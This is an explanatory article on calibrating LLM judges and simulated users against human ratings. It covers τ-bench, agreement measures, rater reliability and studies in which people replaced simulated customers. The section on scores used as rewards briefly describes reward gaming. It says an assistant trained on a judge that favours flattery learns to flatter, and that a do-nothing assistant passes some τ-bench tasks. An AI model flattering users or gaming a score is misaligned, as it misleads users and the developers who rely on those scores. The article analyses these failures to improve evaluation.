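# Human-grounded evaluation of dialogue systems: calibrating LLM judges and simulated users against people

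## What does it mean to ground dialogue evaluation in human judgement?

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, either to complete a task, such as changing a flight, or simply to talk. Evaluating one means scoring how well it does this. In human-grounded evaluation, the scores come from people or from an automatic procedure that researchers have checked against people. The direct method is to recruit users, let them talk to the system and ask what they thought of it, but this is slow. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations about maths problems and document writing between 107 paid participants and nine systems. The conversations took more than twenty minutes each, and the collection cost about $10,000. A developer who changes a system every week cannot repeat this for each version, and recruiting new participants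 each time makes the results hard to compare.

Developers have therefore turned to large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, to replace people in both roles, with one model playing the user and another scoring the conversation. How well either model substitutes for a person has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on what counts as agreement with people.

### The test loop

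Dou and colleagues use three symbols for the arrangement. The user simulator, πᵤ, writes the user's side of the conversation. The assistant, πₐ, is the system under test, either a plain chatbot or an agent that also uses software tools. The rater, πᵣ, produces a score at the end. "Evaluator" is the general word for whatever fills the rater's role, whether an LLM judge (a language model that scores in place of a human rater), a simulator that also fills in a survey, or a fixed rule.

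At turn t, the simulator writes a message based on the user's goal and background (Iᵤ), a message style (Sᵤ), and the conversation so far (Hₜ₋₁). The assistant replies based on its own information (Iₐ), the same history, and the new message. This repeats, with each exchange added to the history, until the conversation ends. The rater then scores either the whole history or something extracted from it, such as a finished document. The simulator and assistant must have different information, because an assistant that had Iᵤ from the start could finish the task without any conversation.

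*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) consists of 165 customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. In one task, the simulator receives a brief that the assistant never sees. It plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is sad and in debt, and she writes short messages. The assistant has the shop's policy and a set of tools that read and change the order database.

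In a good run, Mei Davis makes her request and the assistant looks up the order. The policy allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the assistant tells her that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. She chooses the return, and the assistant files it. The evaluator is a fixed rule that compares the final database with the one correct outcome and searches the assistant's messages for the two amounts. The score is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad conversation can still score 1. For example, an assistant that breaks the shop's policy by filing the return without asking Mei Davis to confirm it still passes.

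The rule also doesn't check whether the assistant was curt with a sad customer, but an LLM judge can. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* combines several evaluators in a similar example about refunding a frustrated customer. Fixed checks confirm that the ticket is closed, that the refund went through and was no more than $100, and that the conversation took at most ten turns. A model with written criteria then judges whether the assistant showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly.

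Human data can enter this loop in several places. Most obviously, a person can play Mei Davis instead of a simulator. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for all 165 tasks with 451 participants in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, keeping the assistant and the scoring rule the same. The resulting conversations can be used to evaluate or train simulators, and any difference between results with simulated and real users is the simulation gap. The person who held the conversation can also rate it afterwards (a first-person rating), as Zhou and colleagues' participants did for task success, efficiency and willingness to use the assistant again. Someone else can also rate the conversation from its transcript (a third-person rating). Either rater can add a rationale, a written reason for the rating. A developer can learn more from "I had to ask twice what the exchange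 would save" than from a 2 out of 5.

### From satisfaction surveys to LLM judges

The idea of predicting human ratings is older than any of these models. In 1997 a group at AT&T Labs considered two telephone systems for train timetables. One confirmed each item with the caller and made fewer mistakes; the other confirmed things in passing and took about half as long. Which is better? Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, let user satisfaction settle the exchange rate between accuracy and effort:

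Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ is task success corrected for chance, and each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or of repairs after a misunderstanding. N puts them all on one scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The weights α and wᵢ come from a linear regression on satisfaction ratings. In the illustration, which uses invented data for sixteen users, success received a weight of 0.40 and repairs 0.78. The quicker system scored higher even though it got the task right less often, but the difference in scores was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

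Once the weights in PARADISE have been fitted, developers can estimate user satisfaction without surveying users again. LLM judges fitted to human ratings are meant to save the same work. Walker and colleagues themselves warned against applying a fitted formula to other systems and tasks. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) describes tests that support this warning, using three real systems for email, voice dialling and train schedules. How well PARADISE predicted satisfaction depended on which system supplied the test data, and it could not tell different groups of users apart.

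PARADISE still needed people to hold the conversations. Simulators later replaced them, and for a long time the standard kind was agenda-based. An agenda-based simulator draws a random goal, such as finding a bar that serves beer, and keeps a stack of formal moves such as "inform: drinks = beer". At each turn it takes one or more moves off the top and adds new ones in response to the system's last message. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) points out that this framework is probabilistic, with probabilities that can come from an expert's rules or from data, so the common label "rule-based" is inexact. Agenda-based simulators do not need thousands of annotated dialogues, but *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) reports that writing the rules is laborious and error-prone, even for something as simple as a restaurant search.

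Most of these simulators exchanged formal moves with the system, but some also produced natural language. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016), for example, describes a hybrid in which an agenda picks the move and a neural network puts it into words. *How to Evaluate Your Dialogue Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2021) still listed a simulator that speaks fluent language among the field's open problems. A more lasting worry, raised in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), is that systems that fit one simulator too closely often do badly with another simulator or with people.

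Open-ended chat posed a separate problem because it has no task whose success can be checked. Researchers borrowed BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts the short word sequences a reply shares with a reference reply. In an example from Liu, Lowe and colleagues' *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016), someone suggests seeing a film, and the reference reply turns the idea down and asks for something more active. A reply that accepts and mentions a new film about Turing is just as sensible, but its BLEU score is zero. When 25 volunteers rated replies from 1 to 5, the usual version of BLEU had a correlation of 0.34 with their ratings on Twitter conversations and 0.12 on technical-support conversations, where chance alone could explain the result. The ratings from two random halves of the volunteers had a correlation of about 0.95. This agreement among people is a human ceiling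 against which to compare an automatic score.

An obvious next step was to train a metric on human scores. ADEM, the metric in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), correlated with human judgement far better than word overlap did, which could not even rank four sources of replies correctly. General-purpose LLMs then made special training look optional. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) compared LLM verdicts with preferences from 58 experts and thousands of ordinary users, and found that strong models agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. This result did much to make LLM judges respectable. However, MT-Bench, the experts' test set, uses questions fixed in advance, so agreement there is evidence only about the judge and doesn't show how well it would assess a conversation that another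 model helped to write.

This is now common. *τ-bench* used GPT-4 to simulate the user but scored the results with a rule. Anthropic now says that testing conversational agents often requires a second LLM to play the user, typically alongside model-based judges, and that these judges need to be calibrated against human ones. Google Cloud's product documentation page *Simulate agent behavior* presents simulated users as a standard tool, each with an opening message and a hidden plan for the conversation.

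### Right order and right level

Studies of these evaluators report agreement with people in several ways, and the choice of measure can change the verdict.

**Spearman correlation** compares rankings. Replace every score by its rank, let d be the difference between a conversation's two ranks, and for n conversations without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and values near 0 no consistent relation.

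**Cohen's kappa** applies to labels, such as "good" and "bad", and corrects for lucky agreement: κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the observed agreement and P(E) the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 conversations good, and they agree on 86. That sounds excellent. But chance alone would give 82, so kappa is only 0.22. (PARADISE used a close relative, which estimates chance from the answer key alone.)

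**Mean absolute error** is the average distance between the evaluator's score and the human score. Zhou and colleagues first rescale all answers to a range of 0 to 1, so an error of 0.25 is a quarter of the scale. Absolute error leaves out direction, so an evaluator that always scores too high can have the same mean absolute error as one that errs equally in both directions.

**Expected calibration error**, in the form used for simulators, concerns the assistant's success rate. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, adapted it from a test of whether a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. They sort tasks into levels of difficulty, take the gap at each level between success with real users (hᵢ) and with simulated ones (sᵢ), and average the gaps:

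ECE = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where wᵢ is the share of human sessions at that level. The sorting matters. Imagine an assistant that succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones with simulated users, but on 70% and 30% with real people. If half the tasks are easy, both averages are 50% and the simulator looks perfect, while the calibration error is ten points.

A small example shows how much these measures can differ. People rate four conversations 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and two hypothetical judges score the same conversations.

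| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| Average score | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Spearman correlation with people | – | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Mean absolute error | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Judge A ranks the conversations perfectly but scores each one a point too high, so subtracting one point from every score corrects it. Judge B has the same mean absolute error and the correct average, but it ranks the conversations in the wrong order, which adding or subtracting a constant can't fix.

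Calling a judge "calibrated" may mean that it ranks conversations in the same order as people do, or that its scores are at the same level as theirs. Calibration in the full sense requires both. The right order is enough for choosing the better of two assistants, but deciding whether an assistant is good enough to release also requires the right level. If a developer accepts every conversation that scores 4 or more, people's scores would let through one of the four conversations, while Judge A's let through two. Judge A therefore accepts one of the three bad conversations, a false-positive rate of a third, despite its perfect correlation with people's scores.

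Published figures often measure agreement only on the order of scores, not on their level. For example, Dou and colleagues use Spearman correlation as their main measure, and first standardise the human ratings for each rater. This is a sensible way to remove the difference between strict and generous raters, but it also removes the overall level of the ratings. To reduce noise, they correlate averages over 27 groups of conversations rather than scores for single conversations, so a high correlation in their study does not guarantee agreement about any particular conversation.

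### When the score becomes the reward

This matters more because evaluation scores often also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Yao and colleagues already use the word "reward" for their pass-or-fail check. The practice is older than LLM judges. Liu and Lane (2018), in *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, wanted to train a restaurant-search system with reinforcement learning, but user ratings were inconsistent, often unavailable, and needed in large numbers. They trained a second network to estimate how likely a dialogue was to be successful, and used its output as the reward while training the system with a simulated user.

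This matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, because an evaluator's errors become part of what the assistant learns once they enter training. Zhou and colleagues similarly warn that if simulated users behave unlike people, developers may be optimising assistants in the wrong direction. Some errors would be harmless. Judge A's extra point, used as an end-of-conversation reward, would raise every score by the same amount and so wouldn't change which behaviour scores best. But if the judge added a point only for flattery, the assistant would learn to flatter.

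Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Mei Davis's return shows on a small scale how this could begin. The database check gives no credit for asking her to confirm, so training on that check does nothing to keep a system asking.

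## How far do human raters agree with one another?

Two people who use the same assistant for the same task usually rate it differently. SimulatorArena's participants chose their own maths problem or writing topic, so two of them sometimes worked on the same problem or topic with the same assistant. Dou and colleagues found 186 such pairs in document creation. The two people gave different interaction ratings in 78.5% of these pairs, and their ratings were more than one point apart on a scale from 1 to 10 in 41.9%. Their ratings of the finished document differed in 74.2% of the pairs. Maths tutoring had only 34 pairs, of which 85.3% differed on the interaction rating and 55.9% differed by more than one point.

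This doesn't mean that the ratings are mostly noise, because the two people in a pair held separate conversations. In 35.3% of the maths pairs, one person reached the correct answer and the other did not, so they had good reason to rate the assistant differently. An evaluator should reproduce differences like that, but shouldn't be expected to reproduce those caused by careless clicks.

### Why raters disagree, and what averaging removes

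Some raters are careless. For *Online vs Offline* (2024), Svikhnushina and Pu paid crowdworkers to read and rate chatbot conversations, and rejected 244 of 964 assignments after checking for suspicious completion times and contradictory answers. Careless errors are mostly independent of one another, so averaging several ratings cancels much of the error.

Disagreement caused by vague criteria is harder to average away, because raters who understand a question differently are answering different questions. *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) shows how much agreement can depend on the question, in a small study of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. The correlation between annotators' ratings was 0.94 when they rated each response by itself and 0.26 when they rated each turn in light of the whole interaction so far. The gap is very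 large, although the comparison is not exact because the two schemes covered different sets of turns.

People also use scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 8. Averaging helps only if strict and generous raters are spread evenly over the assistants. If one strict person rates every conversation with assistant A, more ratings from that person will not help. It helps to standardise each rater's scores, as Dou and colleagues did.

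When raters disagree because they had different experiences with the assistant, their disagreement is information about the assistant. An average over many users estimates how well the assistant serves them overall, which is often what a developer wants to know, but it hides the users whom the assistant failed. If raters value different things, such as half wanting a short answer and half a thorough one, the average describes neither group. Averaging also doesn't correct mistakes that all the raters share, such as trusting a confident but false answer.

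### Readers and users

A user knows what they wanted from a conversation, but a reader has to infer it from the transcript. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) measured the difference in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*. Over 45 days, 51 users brought their own questions to people who played the assistant with the help of search engines. The users rated their satisfaction on five grades. Outside annotators, working in threes, then read conversations and tried to rate them from the user's point of view.

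The median of the three readers' grades matched the user's own grade in only 33% of conversations. Merging the top two grades, "satisfied" and "highly satisfied", raised this to 62%, although agreement is easier with fewer grades. Readers did better at choosing which of two conversations the same user had preferred, agreeing with the user 71% to 77% of the time, depending on how Chu and colleagues combined the readers' ratings.

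In 33 conversations, the user's and the readers' grades were at least two apart, and in 29 of these the user was less satisfied. Eight users complained that the answers were too short and three that they were too long. Two complained about slow replies, which are easy to miss when reading a finished conversation.

Svikhnushina and Pu found a similar gap for social chatbots. They took 1,920 conversations that the participants had already rated and collected ratings from three readers for each. The readers' ratings correlated with the participants' at 0.32, while GPT-4's, with detailed instructions, correlated at 0.58. The participants' ratings also separated the four chatbots more finely than the readers' ratings, which showed a significant difference for only one.

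Annotators came closer to users' own judgments in the Alexa study, where their average ratings of single responses correlated at 0.76 with users' satisfaction. An annotator can tell more easily whether Alexa set the right timer than whether a chatbot was comforting.

When the gap is large, checking an LLM judge only against readers can be misleading. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, had two people rate results without seeing the original task. They agreed more with an outside LLM judge than with the simulated user, which had the full description of what was needed. Yet the simulated user's ratings better separated successes from failures. This shows how a judge and its human checkers can agree because they lack the same information. It is not evidence about human first-person ratings, since the simulated user was itself a model.

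First-person ratings also depend partly on what users expect of the model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six models after reading a page that described it accurately, or as a stronger or weaker model from the same family. Before using it, people who expected the stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those who expected the weaker one. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed. The description did not affect GPT-5's scores for the quality of the finished work. Changes in people's impressions depended on whether the model met their expectations and how confident they felt using it, and task performance did not predict those changes. A user's rating is the best evidence of how the conversation felt to that user, but it is weaker evidence of how well the assistant did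 the job.

### Role-players and people with a real need

Many first-person ratings come from people who were paid to play a role. The participants in Svikhnushina and Pu's conversations, for instance, acted out an emotional situation the researchers had assigned. Do people rate a conversation differently when they don't need anything from it?

*Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) examines calls to Let's Go, Pittsburgh's telephone bus information service. It compares 102 calls by recruited participants in a quiet laboratory with 200 calls from the public. By an automatic estimate, the participants completed 80.7% of their tasks and the public 67%. Participants talked more, while real callers interrupted more and asked for help more often. Real callers may have been in the street and worried about missing a bus,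 and Ai and colleagues suggest that the participants were more patient and tried harder.

Such differences can change which system looks best. In *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* (2011), Black, Burger and colleagues first tested competing versions of the service with callers who were mostly dialogue researchers, then put three of those versions on the public line.

| Calls that gave a correct result | System 1 | System 3 | System 4 |
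|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly researchers, assigned tasks | 64.9% | 89.4% | 74.6% |
| Public, real needs | 60.3% | 64.6% | 71.9% |

System 3 went from a clear lead to well behind System 4. Much of this was due to speech recognition, as System 3's word error rate rose from 27.9% to 42.5% on the public line. A text chatbot would not have that particular problem.

The direction of the bias probably depends on how people are paid. *Beyond Turing* (2019) points out that crowdworkers paid by the task want to finish quickly, which is the opposite of the patience Ai and colleagues saw. *What is wrong with you?* (2022) reports that paid testers of an Alexa chatbot were much more proactive in conversation than real users. SimulatorArena falls somewhere in between, because its crowdworkers were paid by the hour and chose their own topics. The two bus studies compared behaviour and success, so they don't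 show how much role-playing changes satisfaction ratings.

### The human ceiling

Even if a judge scored every conversation at its true quality, its correlation with human ratings would fall short of 1, because the ratings contain errors. Classical test theory, a branch of psychology that deals with measurement error, gives the size of the shortfall.

Let each rating X be a true score T plus an error E that is unrelated both to T and to the judge's score J. The reliability R of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from true scores: R = Var(T) / Var(X). The errors add nothing to the covariance between J and X, but they do increase the spread of X. Therefore

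corr(J, X) = corr(J, T) · √R ≤ √R.

If human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, a judge that tracks true quality perfectly correlates with them at √0.5, or about 0.71. Individual ratings in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a study of LLMs in qualitative research, came close to this reliability, with values between 0.492 and 0.545.

More raters raise the limit. If k equally reliable people rate each conversation, their average has reliability

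Rₖ = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

Averaging three raters who each have a reliability of 0.5 gives a reliability of 0.75 and raises the limit to 0.87. The gain is larger when individual ratings are less reliable. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), where people rated how safe streets looked, the limit was 0.37 with one rating per image and 0.78 with ten.

The human ceiling, meaning the agreement between human raters, is lower than this limit. Two raters with a reliability of 0.5 have an expected correlation of only 0.5, because both make errors. A perfect judge would have an expected correlation of 0.71 with either of them. A judge that knows no more than people do can therefore exceed the human ceiling by making fewer random errors. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people compared 175 pairs of conversations and agreed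 with LLM judges 59.0% of the time, but with one another only 47.4%.

The comparison makes the judge look even better when the judge is compared with the average of several people, but each person is compared with only one other. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.715 between a judge and the average of 16 experts, against 0.158 between pairs of experts. If 0.158 is roughly one expert's reliability, the formulas give a reliability of 0.75 for the 16-person average. One expert would then have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of that many colleagues, and a perfect judge would have one of 0.87. The judge still does much better than a single expert, but by less than the published comparison suggests.

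A fairer comparison is how many people it takes to match a judge's accuracy. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge was closer to the group's average than 29 of 36 individual participants, and it predicted that average about as well as two randomly chosen people together. Adding more people to the panel improved the prediction substantially, but averaging several runs of the judge helped only a little.

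The same arithmetic makes GPT-4's advantage over Svikhnushina and Pu's readers less impressive. The readers' agreement on the overall rating was 0.11 by Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. If we treat that as one reader's reliability, the average of three readers has a reliability of 0.27, and its correlation with anything else can't exceed about 0.52. Dividing the readers' observed correlation of 0.32 by 0.52 gives 0.62, slightly above GPT-4's 0.58. This rough calculation assumes that the 0.32 came from averaged ratings. But noise alone might explain why the readers did worse than GPT-4, in which case a larger panel could have matched it.

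Noise in human ratings does not always explain why a judge disagrees with people. Nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so their errors could explain little of a judge's disagreement with them. Noise also limits only the correlation a judge can reach with human ratings. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) notes in an audit of LLM judges that random errors that average zero do not shift the expected mean. A judge that scores a full point above people on average is therefore too generous, however unreliable the individual ratings are. Reliability is also an estimate, often from few ratings, so a correlation limit reported to two decimal places may be far less certain than it looks.

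The more basic limitation is that the "true" score T in the formula is only the average that many similar raters would give. If those raters all miss the same signs of annoyance when they read a dialogue, their ratings can be highly reliable and still wrong about how the user felt.

### One label or the whole distribution?

Most datasets reduce several ratings to one label. For *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), Sun, Zhang and colleagues had at least three annotators rate each of 6,800 conversations. If all three gave different ratings, a fourth person checked the case. The researchers also removed annotators whose ratings were inconsistent with the others', and reported a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.574.

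There are good reasons to do this. A developer choosing between two assistants needs a decision, and a single label is easy to train on and to check. Many questions also have one right answer, such as whether the shop refunded the correct amount, and a rater who gets this wrong has made a mistake. But removing the people who disagree automatically raises agreement, so a kappa calculated afterwards overstates how much an ordinary group of raters would agree. It may also discard unusual but sincere views along with careless ratings.

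Annotators can agree with one another without agreeing with users. In Chu and colleagues' study, annotators rated how satisfied users were with their conversations. The annotators' kappa on whole conversations rose from −0.13, slightly worse than chance, to 0.96 after two rounds of revision and a discussion, but their agreement with the actual users rose only from 33% to about 35%. Majority voting had a similar weakness. When two annotators initially gave the same grade and one dissented, the user agreed with the majority in 48% of conversations and with the dissenter in 37%.

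Keeping every rating is useful because disagreement can be stable and meaningful. Ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5 have the same average as four 3s, but they describe a very different assistant. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied disagreement outside dialogue, with four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each answer. Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately, with kappas from 0.31 to 0.41. If the differences were just noise, nobody could identify the annotators from them. Given a single label and explanation, a classifier picked the right annotator 57% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 annotations from one person, it was right 96% of the time. Some of this accuracy reflects writing style, but the annotators also used the labels in different proportions, which makes it possible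 to model individual raters.

A distribution of ratings costs more to collect than a consensus, and three ratings per conversation are too few to estimate the distribution well. It also includes careless answers, so it still needs quality checks. The consensus is usually the better target for questions of fact, but for tone, length or how satisfying a conversation was, it makes more sense to ask an LLM judge what share of people would be unhappy. When users rate their own conversations, that share has to be estimated from many users with similar needs, because each conversation has only one user.

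## What happened when real people replaced the simulated user?

In 2026, two research groups ran τ-bench with people instead of a language model playing the customer. Zhou and colleagues covered all 165 tasks with 451 participants from the United States and compared the participants with 31 user simulators. Seshadri and colleagues used only 18 of the tasks but recruited in four countries, to find out whether simulators represent some groups of users better than others. When comparing people with simulators, both groups kept the assistant and the scoring rule fixed, so only the customer differed.

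### What it takes to pass

τ-bench has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The simulated customer cannot see what the assistant looks up in the database, and it ends the conversation by writing a stop signal. A run passes only if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and the assistant's messages contain all the required information. If the assistant returned Mei Davis's water bottle but refunded the wrong card, the run would fail even if she left happy.

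This rule only works if each brief leads to exactly one outcome. Yao and colleagues repeatedly tested their briefs on GPT-4 models and rewrote unclear wording until they found no more ambiguity. They acknowledge that tuning the tasks with one model may have introduced some bias. This tuning could also favour simulators over people, because a sentence that GPT-4 interprets consistently may still confuse a person.

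Some tasks are too easy to pass. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the assistant should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An assistant that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an assistant passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks.

### How people and simulators behaved

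Zhou and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each participant read a brief, chatted as the customer with an assistant running on GPT-5.2, and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each went through all 165 tasks. This produced 495 conversations and let the researchers compare people with other people.

The researchers kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role properly and answered the survey responsibly. One researcher also labelled 51 conversations by hand and considered 40 of them good. GPT-5 accepted 34 of those 40, plus 2 that the researcher had rejected. The filter removes spam, but it also means that a language model helped choose the human sample. It probably removed some people who ignored parts of their brief. Such people would tend to make the assistant fail, so the filter more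 likely narrowed the gap between people and simulators than widened it.

The gap in behaviour was still large. The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change the request or the approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

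In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name, postcode and order number, the participant typed only a name and postcode. The assistant later asked which order it was, and the participant wrote "I am not sure". The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, answered the same question in full sentences, immediately wrote that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns with a thank-you.

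People and simulators also reacted differently to problems. In an airline task, the assistant pulled up a booking for the wrong trip, and the participant repeated that it was the wrong reservation. At a similar point in another conversation, GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised and told the assistant to add three bags to the mismatched booking anyway.

Four of the 31 simulators had been specially trained to imitate users or sound human, but this did not make them better at playing customers. UserLM-8B, for example, included an average of 4.8 details such as order numbers and email addresses in each message, compared with 2.6 for people. It also sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

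The assistant passed 63.6% of the runs with people. It passed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" by cooperating, volunteering information and never getting properly annoyed. But the assistant did worse with all four specially trained simulators than with people. They think this is because those models struggled to follow complicated instructions, not because they behaved more realistically.

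### The User-Sim Index

To compare simulators on one scale, Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into the User-Sim Index (USI):

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − ECE) + 100 · (1 − MAE)) / 6

D1 to D4 describe the customer's behaviour. D1 covers communication style, D2 how much information the customer gives and how early, D3 questions and uncertainty, and D4 reactions such as anger or a change of approach. Each is an average over several simple counts, such as the share of polite messages. If a simulator's value on a count is M and people's is H, the simulator scores

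100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

A simulator that matches people exactly scores 100. GPT-4o scores about 48 on politeness, because 49.0% of its messages are polite compared with 15.3% of people's. It scores about 7 on short messages, which make up 1.0% of its messages and 29.0% of people's.

ECE is the calibration error from the first section, here on a scale from 0 to 1 with five difficulty levels. MAE is the mean absolute error between the model's survey answers and people's.

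DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. The table shows its scores next to those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the scores people got when the researchers compared the three participant groups with one another.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1, communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| D2, information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| D3, clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
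| D4, reactions | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Success rates, 100 · (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Survey answers, 100 · (1 − MAE) | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **60.3** |

Communication style alone accounts for about two-fifths of the difference between people and DeepSeek-V3.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote much less like a person and ranked near the bottom of the index, yet it reproduced the assistant's success rates as closely as another group of people did. The best simulator therefore depends on its purpose. A developer who only wants to estimate a success rate might do well with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it would be a poor choice for testing how an assistant handles terse or irritated customers.

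Newer models did not reliably score higher. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 61.7. The GPT family was the only one in which generally more capable models had a higher index.

The score of 97.4 for people's survey answers looks too high. One step on a five-point question is a quarter of the scale, so an average error of 0.026 would mean two people gave the same answer about nine times out of ten. In SimulatorArena, people who used the same assistant for the same document usually disagreed. The score may come from comparing group averages, which differ less than individual answers. Even if people had scored only 75, about the same as the simulators, their index would still be 89, well above DeepSeek-V3.1's.

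Counting words also has limits. The word "instead" counts as a change of approach, even though one participant used it only to ask for the same luggage set in red. D4 covers all of a customer's messages, not only those that follow a mistake by the assistant, so Zhou and colleagues warn against reading it as a response to errors. They also checked communication style with a separate model that classifies text as formal or informal. It labelled 70% of a simulator's messages as formal, compared with 52% of people's.

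The index is also very sensitive to rare behaviour, which matters for the researchers' one attempt to make the simulated user more like real people. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, this persona prompt lowered the index from 70.9 to 64.6. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, but the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%.

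Most of the fall came from D4, which dropped from 73.6 to 50.1. The share of emotional messages went from 1.3%, the same as people's rate, to 0.7%, and this tiny change lowered the score on that measure from 100 to 70. Calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29, which is more worrying because it concerns the assistant's success and doesn't depend on counting words. Still, this was one prompt with one model, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that prompting can't work.

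### Users and the database disagree about success

Simulators can also replace people as raters. Zhou and colleagues looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was near the average for the simulators. It rated the assistant's human-likeness 1.11 points too high on a three-point scale, and willingness to use the assistant again 0.83 points too high on a five-point scale. But it rated task completion 0.15 points too low, so subtracting the same amount from all its ratings would make that one less accurate.

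Human ratings also disagreed with τ-bench's own check. Participants considered 70.6% of the runs that failed the check successful, compared with about 67% of the runs that passed. They rated the other 33% of passing runs as failures or only partial successes. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance were nearly the same for passing and failing runs.

The database check may still be right about the database when participants disagree with it. The chat interface showed participants the assistant's tool calls, but the survey asked whether they had achieved their goal, not whether the database was exactly right. A participant who overlooked a refund to the wrong card could still call the run a success. Other disagreements come from correct refusals, which leave customers without what they asked for. Of the runs in which participants said that a company policy had prevented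 the assistant from helping, 81% passed the check. In other cases the check may be too strict, because it accepts only one outcome even if the customer was happy with another reasonable solution.

So neither measure can replace the other. The database check is better evidence of whether the assistant made the right changes, but it provides almost no information about how customers felt about the conversation.

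### Which customers do simulators represent?

Seshadri and colleagues asked whether the answer depends on who the customer is. Nine groups took part, eight with about 40 people each and one with 22. Each person completed four shop tasks with a GPT-4o assistant. The researchers removed names and personality traits from the briefs so that the instructions wouldn't influence how people wrote.

The first experiment varied only the simulator across all 115 shop tasks. The assistant's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an assistant could easily mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in the assistant.

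To compare simulated customers with people, the researchers first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant. They then chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated success rate averaged 50%. With participants from the United States, the average was close, at 45.2%, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. The assistant succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

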